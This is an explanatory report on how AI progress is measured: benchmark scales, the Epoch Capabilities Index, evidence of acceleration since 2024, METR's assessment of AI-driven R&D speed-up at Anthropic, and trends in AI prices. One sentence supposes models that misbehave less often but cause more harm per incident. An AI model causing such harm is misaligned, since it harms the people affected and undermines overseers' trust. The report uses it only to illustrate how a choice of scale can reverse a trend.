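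In practice, the ranking of models holds up much better than the gaps between their scores. ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, was for years the main test of image recognition. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that when researchers recreated it by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures but ranked in the same order. When experts allowed several correct labels per picture, the gains from one model to the next shrank.

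Something similar happens when AI models do the marking. In *K-Bench* (2026), three AI judges put 1,602 attempts at scientific tasks in nearly the same order, with an agreement score of 0.955 out of 1. They agreed on which models were best, but two judges found that two of the nine models reached 8 on the marking scale, while the third found that none did. Someone using that threshold to date a milestone would therefore get a different answer depending on the judge.

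Even the ranking of two models is not always clear. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, imagines one model that solves about 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of the hardest ones on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and another that solves 60% of the ordinary problems and 5% of the hardest. Which model is better at mathematics depends on how much weight the hardest problems get. A sudden gain is also hard to interpret. On a set of 300 problems, a jump of 20 percentage points means 60 more correct answers, which could come from a broad improvement or from a single new skill that applies to 60 similar problems.

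### Is there a right vertical axis?

Lewis's argument against an interval scale for AI capability depends on two links. A benchmark score has to reflect a particular skill, such as answering mathematics questions, and that skill has to stand for what people care about, such as being good at mathematics. Loose links can still preserve the order of models, but the distances between them are preserved only if both links are almost exact. Lewis gives sport as an example. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. Running speed also helps in football, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football.

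The same problem affects measures with more natural units. Ratings based on wins and losses can have a precise meaning, because doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against any opponent. But a model that beats another in 999 of 1,000 coding contests is not necessarily 999 times as good at programming. A language model's error in predicting the next word also has exact units, but Lewis compares it to human reaction time, which is weakly related to intelligence, so a person who reacts twice as fast is not twice as clever. The distances between models on the Epoch Capabilities Index depend on an S-shaped relationship between ability and benchmark scores, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumed partly for simplicity.

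Lewis has a further explanation for the exponential trend in time horizons, where each doubling corresponds to roughly six more points of raw score on METR's tasks. The time people need for a task may itself grow exponentially with its difficulty. A mathematics student might solve in an hour an exam question that would take most adults weeks with the textbooks, but few people would conclude that the student is hundreds of times more able. If so, the trend is exponential partly because of how long people take on harder tasks, and the logarithm of the horizon is a better guide to ability than the number of hours. Lizka is less concerned about time horizons and counts them among the few measures with fairly natural units.

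One way to choose a scale is to check whether equal steps on it have equal consequences for something outside the benchmark. Hours of human work meet this standard for a manager deciding how long a job to give a model before checking the result. They are less suitable for measuring productivity. A model that can do 16-hour tasks is worth twice as much as one that can do 8-hour tasks only if the longer tasks can't be split in two, and at a 50% success rate someone still has to find the failures.

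Money has a true zero and meaningful ratios, and Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option. They show what an improvement is worth to buyers, but that value depends partly on competition and on how quickly firms learn to use a new model. Economic measures can also disagree with each other. By Lewis's account, AI companies' revenue has been growing roughly exponentially, while effects on employment remain hard to see.

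A client can calculate exactly how much more useful each model is for a particular job, but the answer won't apply to jobs of different lengths. Suppose a client pays $100 for a ten-step job done without a mistake and nothing otherwise. Attempts by the models in the table would earn an average of $0.10, $5.60, $26, $52 and $73. The yearly gains grow for three years and then shrink. For a client with one-step jobs, the gains would shrink from the start. A client who needed a thousand correct steps in a row would still be getting practically nothing in year 4.

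Lewis's argument therefore applies to a single scale of general capability, but not to a scale for a stated purpose. Lewis also accepts that people can often tell that one gap is larger than another without being able to measure either. For example, the difference in democracy between the United States and North Korea is plainly bigger than the one between Iceland and the United States. The objection to reading time horizons literally relies on the same kind of judgement, that one new version of Claude cannot be a bigger advance than the whole earlier history of AI. Most people would agree, but the judgement is too rough to show whether progress in 2026 was 20% faster than in 2025.

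A better scale could still emerge. Early thermometers disagreed because mercury and alcohol expand differently, and scientists had to go back and forth between theory and measurement for a long time to produce a temperature scale that did not depend on the liquid. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes anchoring an AI scale to human reference points, much as temperature scales were anchored to the freezing and boiling points of water. It also raises the objection that what makes a task difficult may differ too much between people and AI for them to share a scale. The strong correlation between how long METR's tasks take people and how often AI succeeds at them is some evidence against this objection, at least for software.

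### Do cheap models catch up?

The choice of scale can also decide whether a developer with a small budget appears to be catching up with the leaders. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a frontier developer, whose spending on training grows exponentially, with one whose budget stays fixed. Both benefit from better chips and methods, so effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for those improvements, grows exponentially for both, but faster for the frontier developer.

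They treat a metric as a function *P*(*C*) that gives the performance reached with effective compute *C*. The function must be smooth enough to have a slope everywhere, and it must never fall as compute rises. A metric is "meek" if, for any starting compute *C*₀ and any two yearly growth factors *b* > *a* > 1,

*P*(*bᵗC*₀) − *P*(*aᵗC*₀) → 0 as *t* → ∞.

The gap in performance eventually disappears, however much faster the frontier developer's compute grows. If the gap persists, the metric is "mighty".

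Every metric with an upper limit, such as a benchmark scored from 0 to 100%, is "meek", meaning that the frontier developer's lead on it eventually shrinks. Both developers move up the same curve. Because that curve never falls and cannot pass the limit, it must level off at or below it. The frontier developer gets close to that level first and then has almost no room to extend its lead, while the other developer can still catch up.

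Provided its growth is regular enough, a metric without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. This means that *P*(*C*) / log log *C* must go to zero. Taking the logarithm of compute once turns *bᵗC*₀ into *t* log *b* + log *C*₀, so the two developers' values grow along straight lines with different slopes and the gap widens forever. The ratio of those values approaches log *b* / log *a*. Taking the logarithm again turns the ratio into a difference, so the gap in log log *C* approaches a nonzero constant. Log log *C* grows extremely slowly. Squaring compute, say from a million units to a trillion, adds only 0.69 to it in natural logarithms.

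The paper's constants are enough to add a low-budget developer to the table. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about 11-fold a year at the frontier and about 4-fold on a fixed budget, so the low-budget developer moves along the same curve at about 55% of the frontier's speed. If both start together, the frontier's lead in accuracy is 11 points in year 2, 8 points in year 4 and 2 points in year 8. Over the same years, its lead in steps grows from 3 to 16 to more than 300. On either measure, the low-budget developer falls about five and a half months further behind each year.

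Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who would see this trend differently. One checks an AI agent's code after each chunk of work that would take a human a few hours, and wants as much of it as possible to be correct. The code can't be more than 100% correct, so the most expensive model gradually loses its advantage for that engineer. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task at an acceptable error rate, and keeps benefiting from bigger models. The two engineers could compare the same two models, disagree about whether the better one is worth its price, and both be right.

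A change of scale can reverse the direction of a trend. In another of the paper's examples, models misbehave less often as they improve, but more capable models can do more harm in each incident. If the rate of misbehaviour halved every year while the harm per incident tripled, a chart of incidents would show steady improvement even though the expected harm rose by 50% a year.

These differences matter for policy because restricting a country's access to chips would only delay it on a capability that has a ceiling, but could keep it behind indefinitely on one that doesn't. If a capability has a ceiling and becomes dangerous once a model passes a fixed threshold, many developers will eventually reach that threshold.

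However, the theorems concern an infinite future and give no date for when a gap will close. Fogelson and colleagues note that a gap can widen before it closes, and may take a long time to close. They also assume that better chips and methods reach everyone. If the leading companies keep their best methods secret, the others catch up more slowly, and if no progress were shared, they would not catch up at all. The framework does not cover winner-take-all contests, because in those even a tiny lead wins the whole prize.

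The proofs also don't establish which curve a real capability follows. Time horizons have no ceiling by definition, but they may not keep rising with compute. The paper derives their growth from the same model of independent steps as the table and from a scaling law, a fitted relationship between training compute and prediction error. Under that law, halving the error takes about 90 times as much compute. If compute grows 11-fold a year, that would take about 22 months, and time horizons would double at the same pace. METR's older estimate of the doubling time, which the paper uses for its charts, is 7 months. Real models have therefore improved about three times as fast as this derivation implies, perhaps because they learn to correct their own mistakes, or because reasoning at length reduces errors in ways that the scaling law leaves out.

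## Did AI progress speed up after 2024?

On most measures that go back far enough, the pace of AI progress roughly doubled during 2024. Researchers disagree about whether that was a one-off change, and about a second speed-up that METR reported at Anthropic from October 2025.

No single benchmark can show whether AI progress sped up after 2024, because benchmarks saturate too soon. Researchers have to combine short records from several benchmarks, using the periods where they overlap to link them.

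### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

The ECI uses a formula borrowed from item response theory, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out:

score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

Each model has a capability, *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, α, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. The S-shaped logistic function σ converts α × (*C* − *D*) into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

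Suppose researchers tested an old model only on an easy benchmark, a new model only on a hard one, and a middle model on both.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | (5%) | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New | (98%) | 73% | 4 |

If both slopes are 1 and the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, the old model's 50% gives it a capability of 0. The middle model's 88% means log-odds of 2, so its capability is 2. It gets 27% on the hard benchmark, which means log-odds of −1, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3. The new model's 73% on the hard benchmark means log-odds of 1, so its capability is 4. The formula then gives the scores in brackets, which nobody measured.

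The two steps in capability are equal, but scores rise by 38 points and then 10 on the easy benchmark, and by 22 and then 46 on the hard one.

However, this result depends on the assumed slopes. If the slope of the hard benchmark is 2, the same four scores put the new model at 3, and progress has slowed. If the slope is 0.5, they put it at 6, and progress has sped up. Testing the new model on the easy benchmark would help in principle, but the three estimates predict scores there of 95%, 98% and 99.8%, and a few faulty questions would be enough to hide the difference. The index therefore needs many models that have been tested on both older and newer benchmarks, preferably with scores far from the top and bottom of each.

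The published fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The researchers left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. A program then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

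Scores change a little as new results come in. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in an earlier edition of Epoch AI's table but slightly behind it in a later one.

The formula also assumes that one number can describe all of a model's abilities. This works better than one might expect, but it misses some differences between companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and several Claude models did worse than it predicts on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. In a related analysis, Epoch AI found that a second number would capture much of what the first one misses. It called this number "Claudiness" and described it as strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

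So the choice of benchmarks matters, and *A Rosetta Stone* concedes that its own set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Item response theory normally uses the results on individual questions, but the ECI uses each benchmark's average. Splitting one benchmark into two halves would therefore make its questions count about twice as much, without adding any new data.

### The break in April 2024

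To look for a change of pace, the researchers fitted a line with one bend to the leading models' scores and estimated the bend's date from the data. The slope rose in April 2024 from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or from about 8 to 16 points a year on the ECI's scale. With more recent models in the data, Epoch AI again found a break in April 2024 and estimated the acceleration at 90%, from about 8 points a year to about 15. For METR's time horizons, it found a smaller acceleration of 40%, in October 2024.

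*A Rosetta Stone* found that a model's capability predicts the logarithm of its METR time horizon fairly well (an R² of 0.85). On its formula, horizons double with about every 4.5 ECI points. A pace of 8 points a year then means a doubling time of almost 7 months, and 15 points a year means 3.6 months, which match METR's first and latest estimates. The match is partly luck, since METR's latest figure comes from newer models and tasks, but it suggests that linear growth in the ECI and exponential growth in time horizons are the same trend.

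The researchers' method also often reports an acceleration where there is none. On artificial data generated without one, it did so 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If there were a one-in-five chance of a real acceleration in some period, and the method never missed one, a reported acceleration would be real only about 40% of the time. The method counted an acceleration only if the slope at least doubled, so the real data, with a 1.95-fold increase, fell just short.

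The break in April came five months before the first reasoning model, although the arrival of reasoning models is the usual explanation for it. Epoch AI's table shows that non-reasoning models also sped up. The best of them gained 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to an updated GPT-4 Turbo, then 10 points in the next 11 months. Epoch AI later drew separate lines for the two types and found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

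The slow year after GPT-4 may be partly due to measurement error. Epoch AI estimates the original GPT-4's score at 126, with a 90% interval of 121 to 130, and the score of a version released three months later at 122. If the lower figure is closer to the truth for both, leading models were improving at a fair pace before April 2024, and the speed-up after that was smaller than it appears. Later scores are more precise, so the pace since 2024 is better established than the earlier pace.

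### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI tried a stricter test, fitting different kinds of curve to the results up to some date and checking which best predicted the later results. This is fairer than checking how well each curve fits past results, because a flexible curve can nearly always be made to fit those.

The study used four measures. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizons. The third combined several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath and a set of mock competition papers, and the fourth came from WeirdML V2, the collection of unusual machine-learning problems. For mathematics and WeirdML, Epoch AI applied item response theory to individual questions. It then fitted eight curves to each measure, where *t* is time in years:

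| Curve | Formula | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | *a* + *bt* | constant pace |
| Reasoning split | two separate lines | reasoning models have their own level and pace |
| Line with an optional bend | one or two joined lines | at most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | pace rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | pace rises by the same amount each year |
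| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | pace keeps rising |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | pace multiplies by the same factor each year |
| Hyperbola | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | growth becomes infinite at date *t*₀ |

Because the horizons are on a log scale, a single straight line means that the horizons, in hours, grow exponentially, while the exponential curve means that their doubling time keeps shrinking.

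The choice of models could have affected the answer, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One included only models that set a record on release. Another included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave a value for every day, either by carrying the current record forward or by drawing a straight line from one record to the next. The straight-line method helps avoid mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress.

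Epoch AI then used expanding-window validation to test how well each curve predicted later scores. For the ECI, it fitted the curves to data up to June 2024 and measured how far their predictions for the next six months were from the actual scores. It then added one observation, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the data. The first cutoff was January 2024 for time horizons, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. To see how fragile the rankings were, it repeated the comparison leaving out single observations, or blocks of a tenth of the data for the daily series. A curve joined the "best-performing" group if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials.

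Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index, however it chose the models. Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit these three measures best. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. A single line fit the WeirdML index best.

The reasoning split has an unfair advantage because the people who chose it already knew which models would matter. A forecaster in the summer of 2024 could not have drawn a separate line for a type of model that did not exist yet. Several of the steadily accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, and Epoch AI says it cannot pin down a precise growth rate. Still, the test fairly convincingly rules out a constant pace since 2023 on those three measures.

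Epoch AI is also cautious about the cause. Models began to write out their reasoning around the same time that companies increased their use of reinforcement learning and let models do more computation per task. These changes came too close together to separate their effects. The trend on WeirdML stayed straight, possibly because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. If so, some of the acceleration on other benchmarks comes from training on particular kinds of tasks, but the early WeirdML data are too sparse to confirm this.

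### A jump, a steeper line or a curve?

Suppose an index had been rising by 10 points a year and then gained 15 in the following year. There are at least three possible explanations. The index might have made a one-off jump of 5 points and otherwise kept to its old pace. The pace might have increased to 15 points a year and stayed there. Or the pace might have climbed steadily, from 10 points a year at the start of that year to 20 by the end, and kept rising at that rate.

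| Points gained after | 6 months | 1 year | 18 months | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump, then the old pace | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Steeper line | 7.5 | 15 | 22.5 | 30 |
| Continuous acceleration | 6.3 | 15 | 26.3 | 40 |

After six months, the steeper line and the continuous acceleration are only about a point apart, but Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is more than six points wide. Averaging over several models helps, but only a few set a record each year, and something else may have changed the pace again by the time the possibilities have separated. The difference matters to forecasters because the top and bottom rows are 15 points apart after two years, which is a tenfold difference in time horizon at 4.5 points per doubling.

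Knowing the cause would help to choose between them. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' spending on compute. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that share fiftyfold, but one that already uses half can only double it. On this view, the steeper line is real but temporary. In November 2026, METR's doubling time was 3.6 months, with no sign of the slowdown yet.

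A combined trend can also accelerate even if no individual company does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of revenue rose. Similarly, a chart of the best model from any company can steepen when a company that was improving faster all along overtakes the leader.

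### Has Anthropic doubled its pace?

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, called the AECI. In 2026 its Mythos Preview model, from a new and larger family, scored well above the company's trend. A comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's figures for that trend, which rose 13.6 points a year across eight leading models up to Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7, which came after Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the trend line, so the Mythos Preview result looked like a one-off jump for one large model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that the jump might be temporary if an unusually large amount of training compute had caused it.

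METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded instead that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had invited METR to examine its internal data and interview staff, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The work lasted eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October.

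According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that the AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the true figure could be lower than the interval suggests. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that the two results might differ because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

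The estimate also rests partly on unreleased models. According to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, METR listed four of them, one from 2022 and three that finished training between July and October 2026. The latest, Model 4, scored 178.6 on the AECI, compared with 174.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Mythos 5.1. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos, but that the internal models rule this out. The internal models raised the estimated speed-up only from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. Mainly, they show that scores kept climbing after the jump.

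Other lines can still be drawn through the same points. dprkay's version, with a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, needs less acceleration than METR's. If the steeper slope starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for the new model to affect research, the factor becomes 1.69. Without the Mythos models, the remaining models climb at 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 of the Mythos line. That gap in growth rates cannot last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. dprkay suspects that the smaller models were catching up by learning from the outputs of Mythos, a technique called distillation.

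dprkay's best guess was that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and had only recently reached 2. The same post allows that the pattern may be noise that happens to match what people already expected. There is also a more general worry about indices of this kind. Benchmark designers respond to new models by writing harder tests, and companies respond to new tests by training for them, which might by itself tend to produce straight lines.

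The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread opened in 2024. The pace of improvement in OpenAI's models roughly doubled in 2024, and because OpenAI then led the field, the overall trend sped up too. Anthropic's pace did not increase until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Perhaps both companies got the same one-off benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic got it later.

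Epoch AI's public scores give this some support. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 19 a year up to late July 2026. OpenAI's rose by about 13 a year from its first reasoning models to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, then by about 15 a year up to early July 2026. Anthropic therefore sped up much more than OpenAI, but the comparison is rough. Anthropic's second figure would be 22 if the calculation stopped at its June record and left out the next seven weeks, when it set no new one. Anthropic had also been selling reasoning models since early 2025, so if they explain its later speedup, the gain would have to come from using reinforcement learning on a much larger scale.

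METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic could remove any non-public information and, according to METR, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers. The missing parts include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which readers would need to separate the effect of AI from other causes. One Anthropic researcher favoured an explanation other than AI, but that factor is also redacted.

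Anthropic had earlier given a different explanation, attributing the upward bend to advances by human researchers, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of what the company published about Mythos Preview. Both explanations could be right, since METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025. The summary also says that Mythos Preview's score was less certain because most benchmarks had become too easy for it, and that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could raise or lower the score. This problem is likely to be worse for Model 4.

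Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased the amount of research work by much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Progress comes from more training compute and better methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving methods requires both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of compute for experiments has not sped up, the amount of work must rise by the square of that factor, or four- to ninefold. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates an increase of about tenfold.

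Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold. That is close to the calculated figure, but the calculation's assumptions are loose enough to fit a wide range of answers, and people's impressions of their own productivity are weak evidence. The exact size of the speed-up in AI progress matters to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold for progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, where AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed that threshold. The AECI alone cannot show whether it has, because the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values below and above two.

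### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind's October 2026 report, by contrast, shows a steadily rising index with no significant speed-up. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and greater organisational investment. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI was writing most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

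One model above the trend is not enough to tell whether later models will stay above it, as was also true of Mythos Preview at Anthropic. If Google DeepMind is right about the cause, later models should fall back towards the old line unless the company keeps increasing its investment.

In an interview at the end of November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu sounded less cautious, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). His claim need not contradict the October report. If each improvement takes more work than the last, AI could be doing a growing share of that work while the index rises no faster than before. A company that releases models more often also does not necessarily gain more points a year.

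## Is AI getting cheaper or more expensive?

AI is getting both cheaper and more expensive, because "the price of AI" can mean at least four things. In 2024 and 2025, matching an older model's benchmark score became several times cheaper each year, while running the newest frontier model on the same benchmark became several times more expensive. Indices such as the ECI leave cost out, so a model gets the same score whether its answers cost a cent or a hundred dollars each.

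### Four prices

The token price is what a provider charges per million tokens. Providers usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens, so analysts combine the two rates into a weighted average. If input costs $1 and output costs $5, an average weighted three parts input to one part output is $2.

Price at fixed performance is the lowest cost of reaching a given score, whichever model is used. The frontier price is the cost of running the best model available at the time on a fixed set of tasks, so the quality changes along with the model.

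*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines the price per completed task as the expected cost of generating a correct solution, including failed attempts. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a user who keeps trying needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so the expected cost is *c*/*p*.

Suppose a company replaces its best model with a better one and cuts the token price by 75%, from $8 to $2 per million. The new model reasons at greater length and uses 500,000 tokens on a task for which the old one used 100,000. The cost of an attempt therefore rises by 25%, from 80 cents to $1.

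Now suppose the old model succeeded half the time and the new one succeeds 80% of the time. The company also releases a small model that succeeds as often as the old one and costs 10 cents an attempt.

| Price | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per million tokens | $8.00 | $2.00 | −75% |
| At fixed performance (50% success) | $0.80 | $0.10 | −88% |
| Per completed task, best model | $1.60 | $1.25 | −22% |
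| Newest frontier model, per attempt | $0.80 | $1.00 | +25% |

Ben Cottier's talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* explains why the first and last rows can move in opposite directions. Reasoning models do better on many tasks when users spend more to run them, so anyone who wants the best result has a reason to spend more, even as each level of performance gets cheaper.

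### How fast does a given score get cheaper?

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the price drops to about 8% of its original level in a year, a 13-fold fall.

The study covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes how the researchers looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates over three years. They could choose any model, reasoning setting and token limit, so the cost they counted for a new model was that of the cheapest setting that reached the score.

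Roodman and Bye's main example uses GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. On January 31, 2025, OpenAI released a model that could score 75% at an average cost of $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. Roodman and Bye call the earlier model o3, but OpenAI released o3-mini that day.

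This example is far from typical. At 13-fold a year, the price would fall about 47-fold in 18 months. Part of the difference is that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score. Roodman and Bye estimate that prices initially fall 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, and that the decline slows to 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year, after two years. The price in the GPQA example fell about as much as it would have if the initial rate had continued for a year and a half. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium for it, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

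The rate also depends on the subject. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year on the mathematics benchmarks and 7- to 10-fold on the games. Prices did not always fall smoothly. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), the cost of reaching a given result on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026. A forecaster using only FrontierMath would have found almost no decline in the spring but a very steep one by the autumn.

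Epoch AI also compares AI with older technologies and concludes that AI's price has fallen 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries, measured by how often the price halves. TechSpot reports that battery prices fell 100-fold between 1991 and 2024, or one halving every five years, while a 13-fold fall in AI prices in a single year is 3.7 halvings. But the battery figures cover 33 years, whereas the AI data start in 2023 and the earlier part of the AI curve is an extrapolation. The calculation therefore compares a short period of a young technology with most of the history of an older one.

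### The same data, with prices falling and rising

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, studied the period from April 2024 to November 2025 and found a somewhat slower fall. They took the lowest available token prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used when Epoch AI tested it. This gave the cost of running a model through GPQA Diamond, a set of mock mathematics competition papers known as AIME, or SWE-bench Verified. For each benchmark they fitted the equation

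log(benchmark price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × *t* + error

Here logit(score) is the log-odds of the score, and β₁ measures how much more a better score costs. With *t* in years, β₂ is the yearly change in the log price of models with the same score. In natural logarithms, a β₂ of −1.67 means the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

That was the result for GPQA Diamond, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 11.5. The price fell 11.7-fold a year on AIME (5.3 to 25.9) and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified (0.7 to 32). Gundlach and colleagues summarise these results as a fall of 5 to 10 times a year. The SWE-bench Verified result is very weak because it uses only 13 data points and its interval extends below 1, which would mean the price rose.

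These figures cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, the yearly price falls shrank to 3.8-fold, 7.0-fold and 1.6-fold. They also grouped models by GPQA Diamond score, and the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest group but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. This resembles the fast early decline and later slowdown that Roodman and Bye report.

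To estimate how much of the fall in prices came from better methods, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so competition keeps its price close to the cost of running it. Prices for the best-value open-weight models fell about 4.6-fold a year on both GPQA Diamond and AIME. Gundlach and colleagues divided this by the yearly improvement in hardware and attributed the remaining factor of about 3 to algorithmic progress.

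The factor of 3 is approximate. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of computing falls by 30% a year, but the study they cite for this is titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, and that improvement would reduce cost by 23%. Using 23% would raise the factor to about 3.5. The choice of models matters more. When all open-weight models are included, there is no clear fall in price on GPQA Diamond beyond the gains from hardware.

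Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The samples of frontier models in the study's regressions contain only five to seven data points per benchmark, so the range is rough, but the direction fits the growth in model size and reasoning length. Running SWE-bench Verified on some models now costs thousands of dollars. (The study also finds that scores improve more slowly at a constant cost, most clearly on GPQA Diamond.)

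If last year's best model cost $1 per question, these estimates imply that the same score now costs 10 to 20 cents, while this year's best model costs $3 to $18. The economist Alex Tabarrok's summary of Epoch AI's findings, "Smarter and cheaper" (*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, 2026), is right for buyers content with last year's quality, but those who always buy the smartest model have been paying more.

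### What a price index would miss

A statistical agency would want one figure for the whole market, but the usual method could miss most of the fall in AI prices. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics measures software prices in its consumer price index with matched models, comparing each product's price only with its own earlier price. If a company sells one AI model for $2 all year and launches a far better one in June, also for $2, a matched-model index does not change, even though buyers now get much more for their money.

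Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compares this method with a hedonic index, which adjusts for quality. The data comprise 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, and a capability scale that Zhu estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores using a method related to the ECI's. The hedonic regression is

log *p* = α + β × θ + δ + error

where *p* is a model's token price, θ its capability, and β the extra price that goes with extra capability. The term δ has a separate value for each month. Its change from one month to the next is the change in price for a model of constant capability. Zhu refits the equation in overlapping 13-month windows, because β itself has been falling.

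Between January 2025 and July 2026, the matched-model price index fell by 7% a year and the hedonic index by 40% a year. The 95% interval for the hedonic estimate runs from 10% to 59%.

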